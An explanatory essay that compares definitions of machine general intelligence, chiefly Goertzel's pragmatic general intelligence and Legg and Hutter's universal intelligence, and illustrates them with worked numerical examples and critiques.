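# Defining general intelligence for machines: Goertzel's definition, universal intelligence and the psychometric g factor

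## What should a definition of machine intelligence do?

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since Alfred Binet's test of 1905. Computer scientists took up the subject later and face a harder problem, because the systems they want to compare may have different senses, run at different speeds and have had nothing like a human upbringing. They also have no standard definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers.

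Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) concede in *Artificial General Intelligence* that this definition is subjective, since someone has to judge which goals and environments are complex. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as a system's expected success across all environments that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. Psychologists in the tradition of Charles Spearman start from the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that a general factor, *g*, accounts for statistically.

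Each approach gives a way to rank individuals or systems. It is much less clear that any one definition can settle which of two very different systems, such as a chess computer and a chatbot, is more intelligent.

### Agents, environments, goals and rewards

Most of the definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection treat intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with its surroundings, tie it to success at some goal, and require the individual to adapt when the goal or the surroundings change. Legg and Hutter condense this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

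An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. The environment is whatever responds to those actions. These definitions don't specify how the agent works inside, and Goertzel and Pennachin likewise hold that intelligence is a matter of what a system does.

The agent has to find out what its goal is, so Legg and Hutter add a reward, a number that arrives with each observation and indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can. A designer can set almost any task by choosing what to reward in each environment, as animal trainers do with food. If the goal were built in instead, each agent would have only one. Explaining the goal in words would rule out animals and many machines, because they don't understand language. The arrangement comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI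 that studies how programs learn from rewards.

Their example is a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent and the guess is the action. The environment is the coins and the person who tosses them and pays out. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is $1 or $0.

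With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to guess "one" every round, which earns 50 cents a round on average. Now suppose the coins are bent and each lands heads with probability *p*. Two heads come up with probability *p*², and exactly one head with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so guessing "two" becomes the better policy once *p* exceeds 2/3. If *p* is 0.9, a player who keeps guessing "one" earns 18 cents a round on average, while a player who keeps a tally and switches to "two" soon earns about 81 cents.

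Keeping the tally doesn't help a player against fair coins, and a few early flukes may even mislead them. It helps only when the coins vary. This is why Legg and Hutter's definition refers to a wide range of environments. An agent with a fixed habit can do perfectly in one environment, and that success reveals little about whether it could cope with another.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that representing goals by rewards has drawbacks. An agent that learns only from rewards must discover what the task is as well as how to do it, and we cannot tell from a low score which of the two went wrong. The physical world also provides no rewards. When a person touches something hot, the pain arises inside the person. Legg and Hutter grant that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system, which would interpret the state of the world and reward the agent accordingly. For simplicity, they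 treat that system as part of the environment. They cannot put it under the agent's control, because the perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever.

### Definitions, tests and resolution criteria

A definition of intelligence specifies what the word means. A test is a procedure for estimating how much intelligence a system has. A resolution criterion, used in forecasting, is a stated, observable condition for deciding whether a predicted event has happened. People discussing machine intelligence often confuse the three, so a fault in one looks like a fault in another.

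Legg and Hutter use randomness to explain the difference between a definition and a test. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence of digits random if it has no significant regularity, which means that no program can compress it significantly. This definition is exact, but nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a finite set of statistical tests, such as whether each digit appears equally often. A sequence can pass them all and still have a pattern that they don't detect. For example, the decimal digits of pi do well on the usual tests, although a short program can print them. If passing the tests were the definition of randomness, anyone could build a sequence that followed a rule but counted as random because it passed them.

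The same trick works on intelligence tests. Legg and Hutter describe a program made up of separate routines for continuing number series, spotting patterns in shapes and solving verbal analogies. It might earn a respectable IQ and be almost useless at anything else. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. By that definition the program is intelligent, and nobody could object that the program had gamed the test. Legg and Hutter prefer to state the concept as strongly and cleanly as possible and then look for better tests of it. They accept that no computer can calculate their measure exactly and that any practical test could only try an agent on a finite sample of environments.

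The comparison with randomness shows that a definition can be worth having even though no test captures it. But people trust the definition of randomness partly because separate lines of thought, one about regularities and one about compression, pick out the same sequences. The proposed definitions of intelligence have not converged like that, so an exact formula for intelligence could still define the wrong thing.

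Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 can serve several purposes, including defining intelligence and testing for it. Judges converse by text with a hidden partner, and if they cannot reliably tell the machine from a human, the machine counts as intelligent. Goertzel and Pennachin regard success at the game as sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary, since a machine without a body could be intelligent and still reveal itself when the conversation turned to having the flu. Other critics deny that success is even sufficient. Judges also make mistakes. Legg and Hutter recall a human who failed because a judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. These are reasons not to treat the game as a definition and to be careful when using it as a test.

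A poor test of intelligence could still serve as a resolution criterion. Suppose two people bet on whether a machine with general intelligence will exist by the end of 2030. They need a condition that an outsider can check on the day, so they might agree on a two-hour conversation with a named panel of judges. The panel's verdict will settle the bet even if both people think the conversation is a poor guide to intelligence. But the odds they quote are strictly odds on that verdict, and may differ from the odds that such a machine will exist.

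### Narrow and general systems, and the term "AGI"

Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the usual example of a narrow system. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. A general system can apply its competence to situations its makers did not prepare it for.

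The name "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, arose from this contrast. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", a title he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested the new name. Goertzel liked its echo of the psychologists' *g*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but Goertzel disliked that term because it implied that existing systems were weak and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds.

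Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how advanced technology could set off an arms race. The book came out ten years later, and its preface presents the name as new. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's use of the phrase only some years after adopting it himself.

Goertzel and Pennachin did not make human performance the standard. They preferred "AGI" to "human-level intelligence" because human competence is so uneven that the human level is hard to define for a machine built on different principles. Later usage has often restored the human standard. Stanford HAI's explainer *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* defines AGI as an AI system that can learn, reason and apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks at or above human level. It adds that people disagree about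 what "human-level" means and that no universally accepted test exists, which makes claims to have built AGI hard to verify.

OpenAI has suggested that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra, released on September 3, 2026. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Definitions disagree partly because breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers that breadth enough, and he and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent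 system would not need to read the entire internet first. The two men could disagree about whether the models are AGI even if they agreed on everything the models do.

### Relative and absolute scores

An IQ is a relative score. The psychologist William Stern introduced the original version, in which the tester divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern testers instead compare a person's result with those of a reference group and place it on a bell curve with a mean of 100. American tests commonly use a standard deviation of 15, so an IQ of 130 puts someone in roughly the top 2 per cent of the group. If everyone in the group improved by the same amount and the testers recalculated the scale, nobody's IQ would change.

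Scoring a machine relative to other machines works badly. Legg and Hutter point out that some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that the spread of performance shifts whenever the technology advances. It is also hard to say which machines belong in the reference group, and a company could raise its program's standing by releasing a thousand worse ones. Legg and Hutter therefore want an absolute score, which depends on the agent and the scoring rule but not on what other agents exist.

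An absolute score still depends on how the rule weighs one environment against another. Suppose one player of the coin game always guesses "one" and another always guesses "two". With fair coins they average 50 cents and 25 cents a round. With coins that land heads nine times in ten, they average 18 cents and 81 cents. To put both players on a single scale, someone has to decide how much each kind of coin counts. If fair coins carry more than about 72 per cent of the weight, the player who guesses "one" scores higher, and below that share the other does. Given enough rounds, a player who kept a tally would beat both of them under almost any weighting, so the choice of weights would hardly affect that comparison. The calculator and the early language model are more like the two guessers, since each is far better than the other at some tasks, and a definition that ranks them has to include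 a decision about how much each kind of task counts.

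## What does Goertzel mean by "complex goals in complex environments"?

Goertzel's phrase "complex goals in complex environments" gives success at complex tasks more weight than success at simple ones. Goertzel (2002), in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, credits the phrase to his 1993 book *The Structure of Intelligence* and explains that, all else equal, a system is more intelligent if the goals it can achieve have greater total complexity, or if it achieves them in more complex environments.

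The two clauses apply only when all else is equal, so they don't settle which robot is more intelligent if one achieves complicated goals in a bare laboratory and another achieves simple goals in a crowded market. Goertzel needs a numerical measure to compare them, and he has tried more than once to supply one.

### Complexity as pattern

In the chapter on intelligence in *The Structure of Intelligence* (1993), Goertzel starts from a different phrase, which he takes from a 1975 book on robots by Winkless and Browning. They call intelligence the ability to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions. He prefers this to defining intelligence as adaptation to one's environment, because cockroaches are probably better adapted to theirs than people are. The emphasis on unpredictability helps explain why a championship chess program didn't strike him as very intelligent. A chessboard holds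 a few kinds of piece in various arrangements, so it is far more predictable than the streets of New York, which a rat could get through and no machine of the time could.

Goertzel then tries to make both halves of the formula exact. He defines behaving "appropriately" as maximizing a function *A*, which assigns a number to each state of the system in each situation. He calls an environment unpredictable if knowing a lot about its past reveals little about its future. He distinguishes the exact course of events from the patterns in them. For example, nobody can say whether it will rain in London at noon on a given day next year, but January will probably be colder than July. Goertzel suggests that intelligence works by exploiting environments that are unpredictable in detail but have lasting patterns. No mind could predict anything if past patterns were no guide to future ones.

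If *A* has the same value whatever the system does, every system maximises it. To close this loophole, Goertzel multiplies a system's success at maximising *A* by the computational complexity of the task, and takes the largest product the system reaches for any *A*. Success at a trivial goal then counts for almost nothing. He admitted that he saw no way to estimate anyone's intelligence under this definition.

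When Goertzel calls a goal or an environment complex, he means that it contains a lot of pattern. A pattern in a thing is a simpler process that produces the thing, at least approximately. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) measures a pattern's strength by how much simpler it is, proportionally, than the thing it produces. For example, suppose a 20-character program prints a 1,000-character string that repeats "01" five hundred times. If simplicity is measured by length, the program is a pattern in the string to degree (1,000 − 20)/1,000, or 0.98. A record of 1,000 coin tosses contains hardly any pattern, because almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can print it.

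Goertzel's 2021 paper defines complexity as having a rich variety of patterns. By this definition, a string of random coin tosses is not complex because it has almost no pattern, and a repeating string is not complex because it has essentially one. A city is complex because it has many patterns, from the layout of its streets to the habits of its people. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, is instead highest for the coin tosses.

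To count patterns, one must first choose a measure of simplicity and decide how close an approximation has to be. Goertzel knew this, and wrote in 2002 that mathematical versions of his definition involved arbitrary decisions. He wasn't sure how much these versions added, because nobody had yet used them to calculate or prove anything.

### Pragmatic general intelligence

After Legg and Hutter published their mathematical measure of intelligence, Goertzel (2010) proposed his own, pragmatic general intelligence, in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*. He wanted it to fit humans and practical AI systems, which are somewhat general but also specialised for particular goals and environments. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he leaves open how much weight each environment gets.

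He also separates goals from environments. In Legg and Hutter's framework, rewards belong to the environment, so a kitchen where the agent is rewarded for baking bread and the same kitchen where it is rewarded for cleaning dishes are two environments. For Goertzel, they are one environment with two goals. A goal is a rule that assigns a reward based on what has happened so far, and the agent receives the goal as an input along with its observations.

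The 2021 paper restates the measure, which in slightly simplified notation is

Π(*π*) = Σ *ν*(*μ*) × *γ*(*g*, *μ*) × *τ*(*g*, *μ*, |*T*|) × *V*(*π*, *μ*, *g*, *T*)

Here *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment, *g* is a goal and *T* is a stretch of time. The sum runs over every combination of *μ*, *g* and *T*.

The term *ν*(*μ*) is the weight of the environment. These weights form a probability distribution, so they add up to 1. The term *γ*(*g*, *μ*) is the weight of the goal within that environment. It has to depend on the environment because baking bread, for example, may deserve a lot of weight in a kitchen and none in a lift. The term *τ* is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period of this length and 0 if it doesn't. For baking bread, *τ* would be 0 over a period of ten seconds. *V* is the expected goal achievement, which is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect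 during the period.

Since *τ* includes or excludes each length of time without weighting it, a goal that makes sense over many lengths enters the sum many times. Total reward can also grow with the length of the period. The sum may therefore be infinite, and Goertzel applies the definition only where it is finite. The examples below avoid this by giving each goal one natural period and keeping *V* between 0 and 1.

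Suppose there are only two settings, a warehouse with marked lanes and a busy street, and the goal in each is to deliver parcels. Agent A scores 0.9 in the warehouse and 0.1 on the street. Agent B scores 0.5 and 0.6. If the warehouse has a weight of 0.8 and the street 0.2, A's pragmatic general intelligence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74, and B's is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.52. Swapping the weights reverses the ranking.

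| Weight of the simple setting (warehouse) | Weight of the complex setting (street) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The two agents tie when the warehouse has five-ninths of the weight. Which of them ranks higher depends on the weights chosen, as it did for the two guessers in the coin game.

Goertzel would not regard this as a defect. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) argues that any system with limited resources will learn some things much more efficiently than others, so real general intelligences are inevitably biased towards certain goals and environments. The weights make this bias explicit. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) had suggested choosing them using an "Embodied Communication Prior", under which a thing is simple if agents with bodies can easily communicate it to one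 another. "Fetch the red ball" would presumably be simple, because the speaker can point at the ball. Goertzel hoped to avoid both excessive mathematical generality and a definition modelled too closely on humans.

### Dividing by the cost

Pragmatic general intelligence does not account for the resources an agent uses to achieve its goals. Goertzel's second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides expected achievement by those resources. He combines memory, computing time and energy into a single number, *Q*. Because an agent's resource use may vary, the formula also includes the probability of each value of *Q*, and in effect averages 1/*Q* over them.

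Suppose agent C scores 0.9 in every setting and uses 100 units of resources each time. Its efficient score is 0.9/100, or 0.009. Agent D scores only 0.05 in every setting but uses one unit each time, so its efficient score is 0.05. By this measure, D is more than five times as intelligent as C, although it performs far worse in every setting.

That ranking is reasonable for some purposes, such as work that consists of many small independent jobs. With 100 units of resources, someone could run D a hundred times and expect a total reward of 5, compared with 0.9 from running C once. It is not reasonable for a task like landing an aircraft, where a system with a 5 per cent chance of success can't make a hundred attempts. People also disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should include resource use at all.

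The formula has a less obvious problem with agents whose resource use varies between runs. Imagine an agent that gives up at once in half of its runs, using 1 unit and achieving nothing, and succeeds completely in the other half, using 199 units. On average it uses 100 units, and its average achievement is 0.5. One would expect a steadier agent that always succeeds using 100 units to score twice as high, but its efficient score is 1/100, or 0.01, while the first agent's is about 0.25. This happens because the formula multiplies average achievement by the average value of 1/*Q*, and the 1-unit runs dominate that average even though they failed. Dividing average achievement by average resource use would give the steadier agent 0.01 and the first agent 0.005.

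In the 2021 paper, Goertzel mentions the alternative of treating time, memory and energy as separate objectives alongside success at the goal. One agent would then rank above another only if it did at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Neither C nor D would rank above the other, since C succeeds more often and D uses fewer resources. This avoids the odd results but no longer gives each agent a single score.

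### Intellectual breadth

A system could score high on either measure by doing moderately well everywhere or by doing very well in a few heavily weighted settings. Goertzel therefore adds a measure of generality, which he called intellectual breadth in 2021. In the abstract of the 2010 paper, he describes a measure of a system's "degree of generality" and says that it allows a rigorous distinction between general and narrow AI.

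Breadth measures how evenly an agent's scores are spread across contexts, where a context is an environment with a goal and a period of time. The score for each context is the agent's expected achievement there per unit of resources, multiplied by the context's weight. Dividing each score by the total gives shares that add up to 1, and breadth is the entropy of these shares. In bits, it is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of each context. With four contexts, breadth is 2 bits if all the shares are equal and 0 if one context has a share of 1.

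Suppose an agent scores 0.1 in each of four equally weighted contexts and uses the same resources in each. Each context contributes a quarter of the agent's total, so its breadth is 2 bits. A second agent uses the same resources but scores 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0. Two contexts each contribute half of its total, so its breadth is 1 bit. The first agent is twice as broad, although its average score is 0.1 and the second's is 0.45. An agent that scored 0.9 in all four contexts would also have a breadth of 2 bits, because dividing by the total removes all information about the level of performance.

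An agent can even lose breadth by improving. If the agent that scores 0.1 everywhere raises its score to 0.9 in one context and stays the same in the others, its breadth falls from 2 bits to about 1.2.

Breadth also depends on how finely someone divides the contexts. The agent that scores 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0 does well in two contexts. If we split each of those in half, say into deliveries before noon and deliveries after noon, and divide its weight equally between the halves, the agent has four equal shares and its breadth rises to 2 bits. Its abilities and its pragmatic general intelligence stay the same.

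Goertzel himself says that breadth is largely independent of how well a system performs, so agents that are broad but weak would not surprise him. The breadth measure can still help describe a system if it is reported alongside the system's pragmatic general intelligence. It is a poor way to distinguish general from narrow AI by itself, because a system that is almost useless at everything gets the highest possible score.

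### Does the formula match the phrase?

Goertzel wrote in 2021 that pragmatic general intelligence formally captures the idea of achieving complex goals in complex environments, with the weights *ν* and *γ* measuring complexity. This is true only if more complex goals and environments have larger weights, which the definition does not require. In the delivery example, suppose the warehouse has a weight of 0.8 and the street has a weight of 0.2. An agent that improves by 0.5 in the warehouse then adds 0.4 to its score, while the same improvement in the street adds only 0.1, even though the street is the more complex environment.

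Legg and Hutter use weights that favour simplicity, and Goertzel's communication prior also starts from a measure of simplicity. Reversing the weights to favour complexity works for a fixed list of environments. But no set of weights can always favour the more complex environment if there are infinitely many environments, with no upper limit on their complexity and only finitely many at each level. The weights have to add up to 1, so they must eventually shrink towards zero as complexity grows.

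The formula still captures part of the phrase "complex goals in complex environments", because an agent that learns to cope with a complex environment and gets no worse elsewhere will score higher, as long as that environment has some weight. This fits the "all else equal" clauses of 2002. But the formula does not guarantee that a complex achievement counts for more than a simple one. The 1993 definition had a separate factor for the difficulty of the goal. Multiplying each context's weight by some measure of its difficulty could restore that factor, and would separate how often an agent is likely to meet a task from how much credit it deserves for succeeding.

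Complexity may not be the right thing to multiply by, however, because an environment can be very complex and still easy. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, makes this point about measuring task difficulty in general, not about Goertzel's definition. If a very simple policy earns a high reward, the environment is easy, even if the program that describes it is long. Conversely, some games have short rules but are extremely hard to play well.

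*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) gives three examples of environments with high Kolmogorov complexity that an agent would mostly find simple. The first behaves without any pattern for 1,000 steps and then repeats those steps forever. Its program is long because it has to store all 1,000 steps, but an agent with a good memory only needs to notice the repetition. The second gives the same observation and reward whatever the agent does, except at steps whose number is a power of 2, when the response depends on a complicated formula. This happens only ten times in the first 1,000 steps. In the third, the agent has two possible actions, and the environment is simple unless the agent begins with one particular sequence of actions, which leads to a complex region. If the sequence is 20 actions long, an agent choosing at random has less than one chance in a million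 of seeing that region.

Goertzel measures complexity by pattern, so an environment doesn't count as complex just because it is random. But a goal can still be easy to achieve in a complex environment. A large library is full of patterns, yet an agent already inside it can achieve the goal of staying indoors by doing nothing. Requiring the goal to be complex as well doesn't solve the problem, because a goal could consist of a thousand pages of scoring rules that happen to give full marks for doing nothing.

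Hernández-Orallo proposes judging an environment by the policies that work in it rather than by its complexity. Roughly, an environment is easy if many simple policies do well in it and difficult if few or none do. Goertzel's old factor, the computational complexity of maximising *A*, was closer to this than his later weights are, since it concerned what the system had to do to succeed. But that factor was only a partial remedy, because some goals are extremely hard to achieve perfectly and easy to achieve almost perfectly. A delivery driver may never find the shortest route through a hundred addresses but can easily find one that is nearly as short. A better version of the phrase might be "difficult goals in varied environments", which would make agents less likely to seem intelligent just because their surroundings are elaborate.

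### Open-ended intelligence

All these measures assume that somebody has already specified the agent, the environment and the goal. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, quote Goertzel's definition and Legg and Hutter's, and reject that assumption in both. In their view, general intelligence begins well before anyone solves a problem, when the problem itself takes shape. A newborn baby has no list of goals and no clear sense of where its body ends and the world begins. By the time it has both, much of what one might call intelligence has already developed, and a definition that starts from a finished agent and goal omits it.

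They consider whether a "universal goal" could avoid the difficulty, as Legg and Hutter's weighting tries to cover every computable environment. They think this is absurd, because any action that serves some of the goals within it will work against others, so an agent that wanted everything would have no reason to choose one action over another. In their view, having a goal means taking a particular point of view. They also object to treating the environment as something the agent can discover but not fundamentally alter. When two people get to know each other, for example, neither can learn the other's goals in advance, because some of those goals form only as the relationship develops.

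Weinbaum and Veitas propose treating intelligence as a process rather than an individual's competence. In this process, which they call open-ended intelligence, a network of interacting parts organises itself into an agent with a boundary, a world of objects that make sense to it and, eventually, goals. They draw on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, and they concede that nobody will ever be able to state the concept clearly.

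Goertzel had anticipated part of this objection. In *The Structure of Intelligence* he considered the complaint that it was unfair to assume a given function *A*, since a system might develop its own *A* over its lifetime. He replied by asking what it would mean for a system to do this intelligently, and he thought that any answer would eventually involve a value judgement. The question is still hard for Weinbaum and Veitas. A whirlpool and a bureaucracy also organise themselves and maintain a boundary, and judging which of them does so intelligently seems to require some standard of success. Weinbaum and Veitas may well describe something that Goertzel's formula misses, but they offer no way to decide which of two agents is more intelligent.

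In *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), a paper with Bogdanov and other colleagues on the AGI system he is helping to build, Goertzel recalls that the work of Weinbaum, who goes by the name Weaver, made him reconsider his "previous fixation on achieving complex goals in complex environments". It matched his own experience, since he often redefines or abandons his goals while pursuing them. The formula handles such changes badly. Someone who sets out to write a thesis but drops it to found a successful company scores nothing on the thesis goal, and scores for the company only if whoever chose the weights had included it. Goertzel now thinks that a crisp definition isn't necessary and that general intelligence may have many dimensions and be somewhat nebulous. He and his colleagues still intend Hyperon to achieve complex goals in complex environments, but they also intend it to be an open-ended intelligence.

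The 2021 paper combines the two views in a similar way. Goertzel holds there that neither a single number nor a list of numbers can measure intelligence in general, although a number can measure particular aspects of it, such as skill at achieving goals. Other aspects are what he calls joy, growth and choice. He defines joy as the persistence of patterns over time and growth as the creation of new ones, and gives choice a more technical definition. He says it is not well understood how these relate to breadth, efficiency and success at goals. He is firmer in his view that people should neither understand nor build real systems as maximisers of a single function. He thinks an early AGI should pursue several objectives at once, including its own survival and the safety of humans. It will have some freedom in interpreting them, and a more advanced system will need to be able to revise its goals,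 so Goertzel thinks a formal statement of the objectives means little apart from the situations in which the system has to act.

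## How does universal intelligence score any agent on one scale?

Goertzel leaves people free to choose how much each goal and environment counts. Legg and Hutter fix the weights by a general rule, so their measure, universal intelligence, gives every agent a single number between 0 and 1. The formula is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K* is the environment's complexity, and the environment's weight, 2^(−*K*), shrinks as *K* grows.

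The formula closely follows the informal definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *V* represents the ability to achieve goals, since rewards define the agent's goal, and the sum represents the wide range of environments. But the informal definition doesn't specify how to add up rewards over time, which environments to include or how much each should count.

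### Adding up the rewards

Legg and Hutter compare two agents that earn rewards at different speeds. A quick agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, where a cycle is one exchange of action, observation and reward. An explorer spends 80 cycles trying things out, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent has earned about 90 and the explorer 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on the weight given to later rewards.

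Researchers in reinforcement learning usually settle this by discounting, which means multiplying each reward by a fixed factor below 1 for every cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and just over 0.004 if it is 100 cycles away. An agent with this discount has no reason to plan much more than 20 cycles ahead. But any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Someone would also have to choose the factor, but Legg and Hutter (2006) say in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that they wanted a single test rather than a range of tests that varied with a free parameter.

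They solve this by including only environments in which the total reward, over the environment's entire history, can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines when to give rewards, and the agent tries to collect as much as it can.

The coin game breaks this rule because it pays up to $1 a round forever. If the prize is instead 1/2 in the first round and halves every round after that, the prizes add up to 1. But seven-eighths of the money is gone after three rounds, so a player who keeps a tally learns too late to gain much. If the prizes shrink more slowly, as 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, they still add up to 1, and about 9 per cent of the money remains after ten rounds. Universal intelligence includes both versions, so it gives some credit for learning slowly and more for learning faster. Legg and Hutter intended this. They think that solving a problem immediately reflects experience,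 that an agent might eventually solve it by trying everything, and that intelligence means learning as fast as the problem allows.

### Environments that a computer could simulate

Legg and Hutter include only environments whose response probabilities a program can calculate. They don't include every rule that assigns probabilities to an environment's responses, because there are too many such rules for all of them to have a finite description. Nobody could use a computer to test an agent in an environment without one, and most of these environments would have little structure to learn.

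An environment of this kind can still behave randomly. No program can predict a typical series of coin tosses, but a very short one can assign each side a probability of one half. The restriction also leaves infinitely many environments, with no upper limit on their complexity.

Some people object that the physical universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense, even in quantum theory or chaotic systems. Even if physicists found an exception, a computable approximation would be very accurate in a wide range of situations, so an agent that coped with computable environments would probably cope with the real one. This seems right, and the restriction to computable environments is the least troublesome of their choices.

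### Why simpler environments count for more

The environments cannot all have the same weight, because infinitely many equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, point out that there is no uniform probability distribution over the whole numbers, and the same is true of any infinite list.

Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Their example is an IQ question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, because the *k*th number seems to be 2*k*. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. The tester marks 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for preferring simpler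 hypotheses in the same way.

Universal intelligence averages an agent's performance across environments, so an intelligent choice can still turn out badly in one of them. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player gets the note for answering "yes" and loses it for answering "no". After a dozen rounds any sensible player will be answering "yes" every time, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes". A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent answer. Under their weights, the game in which "yes" always pays should count for more than the game with the shooting, because describing the exception in round thirteen takes a longer program.

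To apply Occam's razor exactly, they need a measure of simplicity, and they use Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is

*K*(*x*) = min { length of *p* : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

where *p* is a program and *U* is the reference machine, the computer that runs it. In words, it is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x*. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short program can print "0" in a loop. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a trillion bits. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2^(*n* − 10) programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

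Kolmogorov complexity is defined for strings, but an environment is a rule for responding to actions. Legg and Hutter therefore imagine a numbered list of all the computable environments and define an environment's complexity as the Kolmogorov complexity of its number, written in binary. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight in the score, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. No program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. The reward in each environment is also at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Changing the reference machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but this can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents.

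Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, although they accept that a complex environment may be easy. Their reason is that Occam's razor concerns the simplicity of explanations of an environment rather than of strategies for succeeding in it.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Legg and Hutter defend the principle mainly on the grounds that people generally consider it rational and that IQ tests reward it. This is evidence about what people mean by "intelligent", but it does not establish that the environments an agent will actually meet are mostly simple. A hospital choosing between two systems therefore could not assume that the higher-scoring one would serve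 it better.

### Comparing simple agents

Legg and Hutter cannot calculate any agent's score, but they can sometimes argue that one agent must score higher than another. They start with an agent that chooses its actions at random. It receives some reward, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. But its score is low because it doesn't exploit even obvious regularities.

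Deep Blue's score is also very low, because it plays chess superbly but does badly in other environments. If describing chess takes 1,000 bits, the game's weight is 2^(−1,000), so even perfect play would add less than 10^(−300) to the total.

Legg and Hutter's next agent is much cruder than Deep Blue but more general. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the highest average, and otherwise it acts at random. They rank this table learner above Deep Blue and the random agent because it can exploit some structure in almost any environment.

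However, the table learner cannot learn the best policy in the alternating-action environment, because it does not record its own previous action. In this environment, the agent chooses "up" or "down" in each cycle. It receives a reward of 2^(−*k*) in cycle *k* if its action differs from its previous one and nothing if it repeats itself, so the best policy is to alternate.

The table learner probably does worse here than the random agent, which changes its action half the time and so can expect half of the available reward. Once the table learner has switched to "down" and received a reward, "down" has the better record, so it mostly repeats "down", which earns no reward. Legg and Hutter say only that the table learner does better in almost all environments, so one exception does not refute them, but this environment is very simple and would carry more weight than most. Their ranking is plausible,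 though they argue for it informally and do not prove it.

An agent that also records its last two actions, observations and rewards can learn to alternate. Legg and Hutter place it above the table learner because it can adapt to every regularity the table learner can, and to others. This is a good argument about what the agent can eventually learn, but a larger table takes longer to fill, so the extra memory could reduce the agent's reward in environments where it isn't needed.

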